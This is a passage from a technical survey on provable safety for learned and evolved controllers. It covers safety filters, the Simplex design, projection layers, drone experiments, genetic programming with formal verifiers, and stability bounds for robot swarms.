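2. If there is such a plan, apply the proposed action. Otherwise, apply the closest action from which a plan exists.
3. Store the rest of the plan. If the search fails at the next step, follow the stored plan.

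For the car, the terminal set can be all states where it is stopped in front of the obstacle. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, 43 metres from the obstacle, and the network outputs a command to hold this speed. After 0.1 seconds, 41 metres would remain, which is enough to stop, so the filter lets the command through. One step later, holding the speed would leave only 39 metres, which is too little. The safe command closest to the network's is now to brake at about 2.5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, after which only full braking prevents a collision.

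The guarantee follows by induction. If a complete plan exists at the start, the system always has either a new plan or the remainder of the old one, and the old one ends where the simple controller can take over. With disturbances, the planner has to keep every state they could cause within the limits.

This design needs little preparation but a lot of computation while the system runs. If the plant is nonlinear, each search is a nonconvex problem, and the solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists. If the plan covers only 2 seconds and must end at a standstill, the filter can't certify speeds above about 10 m/s, even on an empty road. Schoellig and colleagues describe a variant that needs less computation, model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, instead of searching for a plan. If the simulation shows that the backup would no longer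 work after the proposed action, the system switches to the backup immediately.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design also switches to a backup controller, but it is much older. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. Simplex combines an unverified high-performance controller, a proved backup controller, and a proved decision module that switches between them. The backup doesn't need to do the task well. In the one-variable example, it could be u = 0. If the network proposed 0.5 at x = 0.6, a Simplex system might then apply 0, while the barrier-function filter would apply 0.2. This changes the network's output more, but the system doesn't have to solve an optimization problem at each step.

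The high-performance controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. One method, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends for learned controllers, is to run a reachability analysis during operation. At each step, the module computes where the plant could go next and switches if the backup might not be able to recover from there. The analysis must finish within the control period, so its bounds may be loose, which makes the system switch earlier than necessary.

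In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe action. Phan and colleagues tested this on a rover and an artificial pancreas. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance and checks its commands during operation instead, so the backup can also be a neural network. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the system provably prevents collisions, although the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

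### Projection layers

An engineer can also build the correction into the network as its last layer. For the one-variable example, this layer outputs min(u, 0.5(1 − x)). In general, a projection layer outputs the permitted action closest to what the previous layer computed, just as a barrier-function filter does. But when the correction is part of the network, training can take it into account, because the program can calculate how each weight affects the corrected action.

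When the layer cuts the action to 0.5(1 − x), however, a small change in u has no effect on the output, so training gets no signal that the proposal was too high. Engineers can restore the signal by penalizing the size of the correction.

The guarantee depends on which condition the layer enforces. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that the common "safety layers" only try to prevent a violation at the next step, so they would brake the car far too late. It also reports that layers which do maintain safety while the controller and filter are trained together need further assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of the plant.

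### What filters cost in tests

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0, to fly a figure of eight, and put a predictive filter around the learned controller. The path reaches slightly beyond the permitted area, so a safe drone can't follow it exactly. In simulation, the best possible score was 250:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit | Time per training step |
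|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, larger penalty for corrections | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

Adding the filter to an already trained controller from the first row lowered its score by about 10%. This was partly due to chattering, in which the controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter corrects it, making the drone jerk back and forth. Training with the filter recovered more than half of the lost score and made the commands smoother. With the filter on, none of the controllers broke a limit in the final simulated tests. The few violations during training occurred because the researchers had softened the limits to ensure that the filter's optimization always had a solution.

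They then flew a real Crazyflie five times with each controller, using the filter every time. The controller trained without a filter or penalty averaged 263.5 out of a possible 375, and the best of those trained with the filter averaged 316.1. But the controller trained with only a penalty for violations averaged 311.7, so training with the filter added little to the score on this simpler task.

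The real drone also deviated further from the model. The largest error was 0.127, but there were many outliers, and the researchers set the filter's margin to 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The smaller margin made the filter less cautious, but the strict guarantee assumes that errors never exceed the margin, and the researchers had already measured larger ones.

Computing time can be more limited on board a drone. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a barrier-type filter that predicts 1.5 seconds of flight under each of several fallback policies in parallel. In two real flights, a quadrotor reached 11 waypoints among 10 and 12 moving virtual obstacles, and the filter took about 32 milliseconds per step on the onboard computer. A program sent the obstacles' positions and velocities to the filter.

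### Learners that depend on the filter

In the drone experiment, the controller trained with the filter and a small penalty scored 214 when tested with the filter and 31 without it. The one-variable example shows how this can happen. At x = 0.6, the filter outputs 0.2 for proposals of 0.2, 0.5 and 5, so all three lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't train the learner to avoid proposing 5, which would take the state to 5.6 without the filter.

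Gadipudi and colleagues measured this effect with three simulated robots that had to cross an area with four obstacles. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained with a barrier-function filter produced controllers that collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. When the algorithm learned only from the actions the robots had actually carried out, the rate fell to 8%. The remaining collisions occurred because the filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data. The researchers then generated near-collision states artificially and trained the controllers to copy the filter's response to them, which reduced the collision rate in this test to zero.

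They also flew three and five real Crazyflies without any filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. Each drone's controller takes 0.6 milliseconds per step, regardless of the number of drones. But the result is weaker than with a filter. If a robot's velocity can change instantly, their proof bounds how far the robot can cross its safety margin. For robots that control their acceleration, as these drones do, the error from discrete steps can take up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on measurements. When they ran the three-robot controllers in simulated groups of twenty, 3.3% of episodes in random layouts had a collision.

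The simpler solution is to keep the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the controller learns to avoid actions that trigger unnecessary corrections. The controller's dependence on the filter is then a problem only if the filter can fail or someone might switch it off.

### Overcaution

The rule u ≤ 0.5(1 − x) is stricter than the limit requires. At x = 0.6, an action of 0.4 would take the state to 1, which is allowed, and u = 0 would then hold it there. The least restrictive filter for this plant is u ≤ 1 − x, but it doesn't intervene until the last moment, which makes the corrections abrupt. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter for industrial systems in which one parameter sets how strongly it intervenes.

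*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the best performance a learner can safely reach. A least restrictive filter allows every safe action, so the learner can still find the best safe controller. The filter also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no filtered controller can outperform the best safe one. The best possible score with the filter therefore equals that of the best safe controller. In tests on simulated robot tasks, the filtered learners never broke a limit during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

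The theorem assumes that the system starts in a safe state, that the plant doesn't change over time and that the same filter runs in training and deployment. It also requires the filter to use the largest possible invariant set. Engineers can compute this set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for systems with a few state variables. For larger plants they usually have to accept a smaller set, and the theorem doesn't quantify the resulting loss of performance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated quadrotors had to fly a loop beneath a ceiling. Quadrotors using the shielded and certified comparison methods flew more conservatively than those using the paper's own method. Those using methods that only penalized violations either strayed far from the loop or broke the ceiling limit.

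One option is to train the filter as well, since a network can approximate a large safe set in many dimensions, but the guarantee then depends on the approximation. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for high-dimensional systems, states that its safety lemma does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller. Wabersich and colleagues use a learned approximation to speed up their filter, and their guarantee also applies only to the exact version.

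A filter can also stop the system from finishing its task. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind an obstacle and the network always steers straight at the goal. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the forward motion. Since the network proposes no sideways motion, the robot stops there safely but never reaches the goal. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) shows in simulation that such stopping points can attract the system from nearby states, so a small push doesn't free it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also analyzes filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without bound. A barrier function only rules out forbidden states, so an engineer who needs the system to reach its goal has to prove separately that the network and filter together will get it there.

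### Errors in the model and the state estimate

A filter's guarantee depends on how accurate its model of the plant is. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. A filter that still waits until 40 metres from the obstacle to brake will let the car hit it at about 9 m/s. If the engineer can bound the model's error, the filter can allow for it. In the one-variable example, suppose a disturbance can move the state by up to 0.05 at each step. The rule u ≤ 0.5(1 − x) − 0.05 still keeps x at or below 1, but it limits u to 0.15 at x = 0.6.

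An error larger than the bound can take the system to a state where the filter's optimization problem has no solution. Many filters therefore allow constraint violations at a high penalty, and still output the least bad action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimization problem that always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works, though the system may violate constraints before it recovers.

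The filter also depends on an accurate measurement of the current state. If x is really 0.9 but the sensor reads 0.5, the rule permits an action of 0.25 and the state moves to 1.15. The hardware tests described above largely avoided this problem. Gadipudi and colleagues tracked their drones with motion-capture cameras, as did Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, and the obstacles in *Policy Library CBF* existed only in software. If a vehicle perceives its surroundings with a camera and a second neural network, the engineer would also have to bound that network's error, which is part of the verification problem the filter was meant to avoid.

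## Constrained and genetic search for controllers

A safety filter corrects a controller after the search for it has finished. An engineer can also constrain the search so that every controller it returns respects the limit. The engineer can write the candidates in a language that cannot express a controller that violates the limit, or let the search generate any candidate and accept only those that a verifier proves respect it.

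### Restricting what the search can return

In the earlier plant x' = x + u, x must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the search may only choose controllers of the form u = −kx, with k between 0 and 2. The next state is then (1 − k)x. Since 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, the state never moves further from zero. This one proof covers every controller in the language, however the search picks k.

The language also excludes acceptable controllers that might be more useful. For example, no formula −kx can bring the state to 0.5 and hold it there. For most plants, it is hard to find a language that contains only safe controllers but has enough variety for the task. Simpler limits are easier to build in. Writing every candidate as max(−1, min(1, formula)) keeps all commands in [−1, 1], and using a programming language without loops ensures that every program finishes.

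Checking each candidate with a verifier allows programs to be written in a much wider language. The most direct method is to list all programs up to a certain size and verify each one. Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, note that Bar-David and Taubenfeld had already used this method to find algorithms for sharing a resource between processes.

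The verifier has to be sound, meaning that it never passes a bad controller, because a search may give it many bad controllers to check. If a statistical test passes a bad controller 1% of the time and the search proposes 1,000 bad controllers, about ten will pass, and the search may return one of them.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Genetic methods are meant to focus the search on the promising ones.

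### How genetic search works

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one with a fitness function, and breeds each new generation from the better-scoring members of the last. In the classical version, each candidate is a string of bits.

Suppose five bits encode the gain k in u = −kx, as a whole number divided by 16. Let the fitness be 1/(1 + |x'|), where x' is the state one step after x = 1, so a controller that brings the state to zero in one step scores 1. The string 01000 means k = 8/16 = 0.5 and scores 0.67. The string 10011 means k = 19/16, which overshoots slightly and scores 0.84. The algorithm then applies three operations:

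- Selection draws candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness. If these two strings were the whole population, each draw would pick the second with probability 56%.
- Recombination, or crossover, exchanges parts of two candidates. Cutting both strings after the second bit and swapping the ends gives 01011 and 10000. The second of these means k = 1, which is perfect.
- Mutation flips each bit with a small probability. It might turn 01000 into 11000, or k = 1.5.

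Genetic programming does the same with formulas or programs, which it stores as trees. In the tree for 2x + y, the plus sign is at the root, with one branch for 2x and another for y. Crossover swaps branches between two trees, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. The search can therefore change the form of a controller as well as its numbers.

An engineer can limit the possible forms with a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions. Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, use these rules for polynomials:

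- a polynomial is a constant times a monomial, or the sum of two polynomials
- a monomial is a variable, or a variable times a monomial
- a constant starts as a random number between −10 and 10

The program starts from "polynomial" and applies rules at random until only numbers and variables remain, which might give 1.5s₁s₂ + 2.3s₁. Crossover only swaps branches of the same type, such as two monomials, and mutation builds the new branch with the same rules, so every descendant also fits the grammar.

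### What the convergence theorems bound

The mathematical guarantees for genetic algorithms concern the search, not the outputs of the controllers it finds. Rudolph, in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994), analyzed the classical algorithm with a fixed fitness function. The algorithm keeps finding and losing the best string, however long it runs, because mutation can turn any string into any other with some small probability. The chance that the population contains no optimal string therefore never falls to zero.

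The result changes if the program stores a copy of the best candidate found so far. The probability that this copy is optimal then approaches 1 as the number of generations grows. In Rudolph's proof, the stored copy does not breed. Many practical algorithms use elitist selection, in which the best candidate also survives and breeds. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* gives conditions under which these algorithms converge too, in search spaces of any kind.

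Running-time theorems estimate how long this takes. Rudolph (1997), in *Genetic algorithms*, shows how to bound the expected time until an algorithm with elitist selection first finds the optimum. In a simple case, the algorithm keeps one string of 20 bits, whose fitness is the number of ones. At each step it flips each bit with probability 1/20 and keeps the new string if it is at least as fit. When k zeros are left, the chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is at least k/54.4. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most 54.4/k steps, and adding up these bounds from k = 20 down to k = 1 gives an expected total of at most 196 steps.

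That bound depends on a fitness function that rewards each small improvement. Without one, the program may have to flip all 20 bits correctly at once, and the only general bound is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶ steps, far more than it would take to try all of the roughly one million strings.

Neither kind of theorem bounds what the resulting controller does in a state that the fitness function doesn't test. Suppose the fitness function tests a controller for x' = x + u at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and rewards it for bringing the state to zero. The controller u = −x gets a perfect score. So does

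u = −x + 100x(x² − 0.25)(x² − 1)

because the added term is zero at all five test states. From x = 0.75, however, this controller sends the state to about −10. Both controllers are global optima, so an algorithm that has converged may return either. Many programs deduct points for long formulas, which would favour the first one here, but a short formula can also be wrong between test points.

Engineers often subtract a penalty from the fitness when a candidate breaks a limit. This gives no guarantee either. If a safe controller scores 4, and a faster one scores 10 but incurs a penalty of 5, the faster one still wins. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found when they trained their drone with a penalty but no filter. A larger penalty can keep a controller with a known violation from winning, but it has no effect on violations that the tests miss.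 The second controller above, for example, incurs no penalty because it stays within the limit at all five test states.

### Bounding evolved formulas with intervals

Interval arithmetic can bound the output of an evolved formula over a whole range of inputs, as it does for a network. Maarten Keijzer proposed this in 2003 for symbolic regression, which uses genetic programming to fit formulas to data. Division is a particular problem because evolved formulas often contain it, and a divisor can pass through zero between two data points.

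Suppose the search returns this controller for x between 0 and 1:

u = −0.5x + 0.00001/(x − 0.505)

If the engineer tests the controller at every multiple of 0.01, the nearest test points to 0.505 are 0.50 and 0.51. At those points the second term is only ±0.002, so the controller looks almost identical to −0.5x. But as x approaches 0.505, the command grows without bound. Interval arithmetic detects this because the divisor lies in [0, 1] − 0.505 = [−0.505, 0.495], which contains zero. The program rejects the formula without finding the exact point where it fails.

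An older remedy, protected division, returns a fixed number such as 1 when the divisor is exactly zero. This prevents the program from crashing, but near 0.505 the formula above would still produce enormous commands.

Interval arithmetic can also reject a harmless formula. The divisor x² − x + 0.3 is never below 0.05, but for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds it by [0, 1] − [0, 1] + 0.3 = [−0.7, 1.3], which includes zero. Splitting the range of x into 21 equal pieces is enough to show that the divisor stays positive. Rewriting it as (x − 0.5)² + 0.05 also works and gives [0.05, 0.3] without any splitting. If the search rejects every formula that fails the interval test, it will tend to evolve formulas written in ways that are easy to bound. Set-based training has a similar effect on networks.

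Gabriel Kronberger and colleagues developed shape-constrained symbolic regression, which extends the method to the slope of a formula. The program differentiates each candidate and bounds the derivative with interval arithmetic. For u = −0.5x − 0.2x³ and x in [−1, 1], the derivative is −0.5 − 0.6x², which lies in [−1.1, −0.5], so the command u falls as x rises throughout this range. Slope bounds can prove response limits, such as a rule that the controller must brake harder as the gap shrinks, but proving outcome limits still requires a model of the plant.

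### Breeding a controller together with its proof

For outcome limits, Verdier and Mazo breed pairs, each consisting of a controller and a function V that is meant to prove it correct. The plant has to get from a set of starting states to a goal region without leaving a safe region. V combines the roles of a Lyapunov function and a barrier function. In continuous time, it must meet three conditions:

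- V is at most zero at every starting state.
- V is above zero on the edge of the safe region.
- Wherever V is at most zero, outside the goal, it falls at a rate of at least some fixed γ > 0.

The plant starts with V at or below zero, so it can't reach the edge of the safe region while V keeps falling. V also can't fall forever, because it has a lowest value in the safe region. The plant must therefore reach the goal.

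One of the evolved pairs balances a pendulum on a cart. With s₁ for the angle from upright and s₂ for the angular velocity, and with rounded coefficients, it is

V = 23.1s₁² + 11.6s₁s₂ + 17.9s₂² − 14.5

u = −11.1s₁ − 9.3s₂, clipped to [−6, 6]

The starting states have both variables between −0.5 and 0.5. Among them, V is largest at the corner (0.5, 0.5), where it is about −1.3, so the first condition holds. The safe region allows angles up to 2π and velocities up to 10, and on its edge V is above 800. The third condition holds, for example, when the pendulum is at rest at an angle of 0.5, where V falls by nearly 60 per second. A solver has to prove this condition at every state where V is at most zero and the pendulum is outside the goal. These states and the goal together make up about 1% of the safe region, and the proof does not cover the rest.

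#### The search loop

The search follows the same pattern of proposals and counterexamples as the training of neural certificates, with breeding in place of gradient descent:

1. Generate a random population of pairs that obey the grammar.
2. Tune the constants in each pair, using a separate evolutionary algorithm for numbers called CMA-ES, so that the conditions hold at a sample of states.
3. Send each pair that passes at every sampled state to an SMT solver, dReal. If the solver finds a possible violation, add states from it to the sample.
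4. Compute the fitness, copy the best pairs into the next generation and breed the rest by crossover and mutation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solver has proved all the conditions for some pair, or the generations run out.

Half of the fitness comes from the sampled states and half from the solver. The sampled part measures how badly a pair fails, which guides the search, while the solver part adds 1 for each condition proved and 0 otherwise. The total reaches its maximum only if the solver has proved every condition, so an optimal fitness does imply a guarantee here.

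dReal handles sines, exponentials and other functions for which no program can decide every question exactly. It reports either that no violation exists or that one exists if the conditions are relaxed by a small amount δ. The first answer is a proof, but the second may be a false alarm. Verdier and Mazo therefore make the sampled conditions stricter by at least δ, so that the pairs that pass have some margin.

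#### Results

Verdier and Mazo ran the search ten times on each of five plants, using 14 processor cores. These are the average times:

| Plant | State variables | Controller acts continuously | Controller acts at intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 3.6 s | 50 s |
| Polynomial | 2 | 7.9 s | 107 s |
| Polynomial | 3 | 13 s | Solver ran out of time |
| Pendulum | 2 | 34 s | No solution in 200 rounds |
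| Pendulum on a cart | 2 | 12 s | 179 s |

The setting in the last column is closer to how a digital controller works. Such a controller acts on its latest measurement, so the solver has to treat the current state, the measured state and the time since the measurement as separate variables. For the plant with three state variables, this makes seven variables, and dReal exceeded its 20-second limit on every candidate in a generation.

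However, Verdier and Mazo fixed the forms of V and u in these runs, so the search only tuned constants. This also affects their comparison with ROCS, a tool that divides the state space into cells and computes a look-up table. For the pendulum on a cart, they report that ROCS took 400 seconds and produced a controller with 26,340 cells, while their method, given the forms of V and u in advance, took 179 seconds and produced a short formula.

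In the first of two other tests of the search for a form, the controller switches a DC-DC boost converter, which raises a voltage, between two modes. Only three of ten runs found a solution within 200 generations, and those three took roughly 35 to 50 minutes each. Verdier and Mazo helped the search by including hand-designed barrier terms and always choosing the mode in which V falls faster.

The second case is a plant with three state variables that no continuous controller can settle exactly at its target. The goal was only to reach a box around the target, which a continuous controller might still do. The grammar allowed linear, polynomial and discontinuous controllers. Seven of ten runs succeeded, taking 20 minutes on average. Six of the resulting controllers were discontinuous, and one was a polynomial, which an engineer who knew only the theorem about the exact target might never have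 tried.

In an earlier version, *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming* (Verdier and Mazo, 2018), the controller instead chose from a fixed list of commands at each measurement, and the search evolved only V. The search found a solution in 49 of 50 runs on similar plants, including nine of ten on the polynomial plant with three variables, where the average time was 205 seconds. When the search also evolved the commands for the pendulum on a cart, the average time was 268 seconds, and one run returned a single linear formula that needed no switching.

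These proofs show that the plant reaches the goal, but not that it stays there. Proving that it stays requires further conditions on V. Verdier and Mazo could prove these conditions for only 19 of the 49 solutions from 2018, but for nine of the ten continuous controllers for the pendulum on a cart in 2020.

### Tasks with a timetable

*Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2020) uses signal temporal logic to specify tasks with deadlines or several stages. This logic adds times to operators such as "always" and "eventually". In one task, a robot must always stay inside a square area and visit each of three regions between 5 and 25 seconds after the start.

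A rule in this logic has a score as well as a true-or-false value. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, a closest approach of 1.3 metres scores 0.3 and one of 0.8 metres scores −0.2. The search can therefore rank candidates by how close they come to satisfying the rule, even when all of them fail.

The program first evolves controllers against a few simulated runs, then evolves disturbances to make the best controller fail. If none of them does, CORA computes the closed loop's reachable set. If part of the set breaks the rule, the program traces that part back to a starting state, adds the state to the simulations, and runs the genetic search again. It can trace back to the starting state because CORA's polynomial zonotopes preserve the dependence on it. If the set seems to satisfy the rule, an SMT solver checks whether it does, because the numerical search for the lowest score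 might have missed the worst point.

All ten runs of each task ended with a proved controller:

| Task | State variables | Median time | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns left for 1 s | 4 | 42 min | 204 min |
| Same turn, with limits on the commands | 4 | 61 min | 117 min |
| Robot visits three regions within 25 s | 4 | 24 min | 62 min |
| Aircraft completes a landing manoeuvre in 18 to 20 s | 3 | 165 min | 423 min |

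These times exclude planning a reference path, which took up to about 14 minutes. The guarantees cover bounded disturbances, but hold only until the manoeuvre ends.

Verdier and colleagues wrote the limits on the commands into the specification instead of the grammar. Clipping in the grammar is the easiest way to restrict a candidate and would have enforced the limits automatically, but it creates sharp corners that make the reachable set harder to compute, which can complicate the rest of the proof.

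For the landing, the evolved controller is a formula that fits in a 916-byte text file, while a look-up table from earlier work occupies 2.87 megabytes, or 0.15 megabytes after compression. However, the table took only about 12 minutes to compute. Spending longer on the search makes sense if the controller has to run on a small onboard chip, since the engineer has to run the search only once.

### Breeding software with a model checker

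Katz and Peled use genetic search to generate software rather than controllers for physical plants. Their main example is mutual exclusion, in which two processes share a resource and must never use it at the same time. The search must find the code that each process runs before and after using the resource. The specification also requires that any process requesting the resource eventually gets it.

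A model checker verifies each candidate by exploring every state that the two processes can reach together. Since they share only a few bits, this is a finite set. An ordinary model checker answers yes or no, which gives a search little direction, so Katz and Peled distinguish four levels for each property:

1. No run of the program satisfies the property.
2. Some runs satisfy it.
3. The only failures are infinite runs that keep avoiding a path that would satisfy it.
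4. All runs satisfy it.

A program earns no credit for letting processes in eventually until it has been shown to keep them apart.

The search starts with 150 random programs and runs for up to 2,000 rounds. In each round it picks five programs, creates 150 mutated versions without crossover, and selects five from the whole group. Many runs first arrived at an algorithm that could leave one process waiting forever. In one of these runs, a mutation added a line that lowered the fitness slightly by making the program longer. A later mutation changed a loop condition and produced a correct algorithm similar to Dekker's, the classic solution. With a wider set of instructions, the search also found two algorithms that Katz and Peled consider arguably simpler than Peterson's, another well-known solution.

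For programs without loops, they replace the model checker with Z3, an SMT solver. One task was to compute the average of two whole numbers X and Y, rounded down. The obvious program adds them and halves the sum, but Z3 returned a counterexample with large inputs. With 8-bit numbers, for instance, 200 + 100 overflows to 44, and half of that is 22 instead of 150. The next candidate halved each number before adding. This fails when both are odd, since 3 and 5 become 1 and 2, which add up to 3 instead of 4. The search then produced

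(X and Y) + half of (X xor Y)

where "and" keeps the bits that both numbers share and "xor" keeps those in which they differ. For 3 and 5 this gives 1 + 3 = 4. Z3 proved that it is correct for every pair of inputs of the chosen width.

Katz and Peled state that their method "does not guarantee to always succeed" and that a user has to adjust the specification and settings. If the search fails, the user gets either no correct program or a program that satisfies only some of the properties, with a report of which ones. The verdict on each property is still reliable.

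No algorithm can verify every program that must work with any number of processes, so Katz and Peled check many particular cases and accept a program that passes them. They describe this as strong evidence, not a guarantee. The same approach is better suited to finding errors. They used genetic search to look for arrangements of processes that make α-core, a published protocol for coordinating processes, fail, and they found one. They then used genetic search to find a correction, which changes a single line, and checked it against the failing arrangements the search had found.

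### Formulas compared with networks

An evolved formula is easier to verify than a network because it has far fewer parts. The pendulum controller has two coefficients and a clip, while even the small cruise-control network has 100 neurons. In the timetable experiments, computing reachable sets took only 2 to 13% of the total time. Engineers can also read a short formula and store it on almost any chip.

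The search is the weak part of this method. Training a network uses gradients, which show how to improve every weight at once, but breeding controllers relies on many random changes, so running times are unpredictable. For the car's left turn, the fastest run took 17 minutes and the slowest 204. A failed search also doesn't show that no solution exists, since the grammar may be too narrow or the run too short. Verdier and Mazo recommend putting expert knowledge into the grammar, which makes the method less automatic.

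Networks also have the advantage on larger problems. The controllers found by genetic search handle at most four state variables, compared with six for neural certificates and 12 for the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP. A controller that steers from camera images has thousands of inputs, which a short formula is unlikely to turn into good steering commands.

An engineer can also evolve a network's weights and then verify the result. Verification requires only the final weights, so evolving them makes the proof neither easier nor harder unless the fitness function rewards tight bounds. Verification can instead alternate with training. *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020) does this with reinforcement learning and a finite model of the plant, to replace large look-up tables with networks.

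Language models can also generate candidates. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models rewrite programs, automatic evaluators score them, and the best ones are rewritten further. A score from test runs has the same limits as any other fitness function. But for a simplified arithmetic circuit intended for its AI chips, Google also required a check that the circuit still computed the right results. A sound verifier protects against bad candidates whether they come from a language model or from mutation. To check a controller, the verifier would also need a model of the plant.

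Very few papers give proofs for controllers found by genetic search. Much of the work on physical plants comes from one group in Delft, starting with *Formal Controller Synthesis via Genetic Programming* (Verdier and Mazo, 2017). Verdier and Mazo cite earlier work that used genetic programming to find controllers or Lyapunov functions, but say that it gave no formal guarantees. Their own case studies use mathematical models of plants, not hardware, and mostly compare running times with figures from other papers. The results show that the method works on small plants, but are not enough to predict how often it would succeed on a new one.

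## Swarms and other systems with emergent behaviour

A robot swarm is a group of simple, usually identical robots that carry out a task together without a central controller. Each robot reacts to its surroundings and to nearby robots, and engineers call the resulting group behaviour emergent.

Some optimization methods also rely on emergent behaviour. In ant-colony optimization, a program builds many routes through a network and strengthens the links on the shorter ones, so that later routes are more likely to use those links. In particle swarm optimization, candidate solutions move through the space of possible solutions, each drawn towards the best points found so far. Groups of learning agents, such as drones trained together by reinforcement learning, also show emergent behaviour, because each agent's surroundings include the others.

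A limit on each unit doesn't automatically give a limit on the group. Suppose every car in a queue uses the same cruise controller, and an engineer has proved that no car brakes more than 10% harder than the car ahead. If the first car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the second may brake at 1.1 m/s² and the third at 1.21 m/s². The 21st may brake at 6.7 m/s², which is an emergency stop. Every car stays within its limit, but the hardest braking that limit allows grows with the length of the queue.

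*Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* describes emergent phenomena as by definition irreducible to the properties of the units. In the queue, though, we can easily derive the worst braking from each car's limit if we also know how many cars there are and which car follows which. A proof about a group therefore needs a model of the interactions, much as a proof of an outcome limit needs a model of the plant.

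### A bound on how far a swarm spreads

For simple interaction rules, an engineer can derive a limit on the group by hand. Suppose each robot sets its velocity by adding up one term for every other robot:

velocity of robot i = sum of g(xᵢ − xⱼ) over all other robots j

g(y) = −y · (a − b·exp(−‖y‖²/c))

Here xᵢ is the position of robot i, and a, b and c are positive numbers with b larger than a. The term with a pulls robots together, and the term with b pushes them apart when they are close. *On the Stability of Swarms with Second Order Agent Dynamics* plots this function for a = 1, b = 10 and c = 1. With these values, two robots attract each other when they are more than √(c·ln(b/a)) = 1.52 units apart and repel each other when they are closer.

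The centre of the swarm never moves, since any two robots affect each other equally and in opposite directions. Now take one robot at distance d from the centre of a swarm of M robots. The attraction terms add up to a pull of aMd towards the centre. Each repulsion term is at most b·√(c/2)·e^(−1/2), which is 4.29 here, so the other robots together push outwards with at most 4.29 × (M − 1). The pull grows with d and the push doesn't, so beyond a certain distance the robot must move inwards. Every robot therefore ends up within

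ε = (b/a) · √(c/2) · e^(−1/2)

of the centre, or 4.29 units, however many robots there are. In effect, this proof uses the squared distance from the centre as a Lyapunov function that falls whenever the robot is outside the radius. It also gives a time limit. A robot that starts at distance d₀ arrives within (1/a)·ln(d₀/ε), so from 100 units away it takes at most 3.2 units of time. A second Lyapunov function, the total potential energy of all the pairs, shows that the robots settle into a fixed arrangement instead of circling.

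The bound is loose because it assumes that every repulsion term is at its maximum and points straight outwards. Two robots settle 1.52 units apart, so each is 0.76 from the centre, but the bound for M = 2 is 2.14.

The assumptions are a bigger problem. The robots have no size, and each one knows the exact position of every other robot, at any distance and without delay. Each can also change its velocity instantly. *On the Stability of Swarms with Second Order Agent Dynamics* relaxes this last assumption by making velocity part of each agent's state.

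The bound also doesn't rule out collisions. The repulsion fades to zero as two robots meet, and the circle is the same size for a thousand robots as for ten. Ruling out collisions requires a condition for each pair of robots, as in a joint barrier-function filter.

The proof also assumes that robots adjust their velocity continuously, but a digital controller holds it constant for a short period. With a period of 0.1 and M robots, the attraction alone multiplies a robot's distance from the centre by 1 − 0.1M at each step. This factor is 0 for ten robots but −2 for thirty, so a robot 100 units from the centre moves to about 200 units away on the other side, and overshoots even further at the next step. With more than 20 robots, the swarm can fly apart even though each robot still follows the same rule.

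### Stability in particle swarm optimization

In particle swarm optimization, each particle is a candidate solution, such as a list of controller gains. The program stores the best point that each particle has visited, p, and the best point that its group has visited, g. At every step it updates the particle's velocity v and position x:

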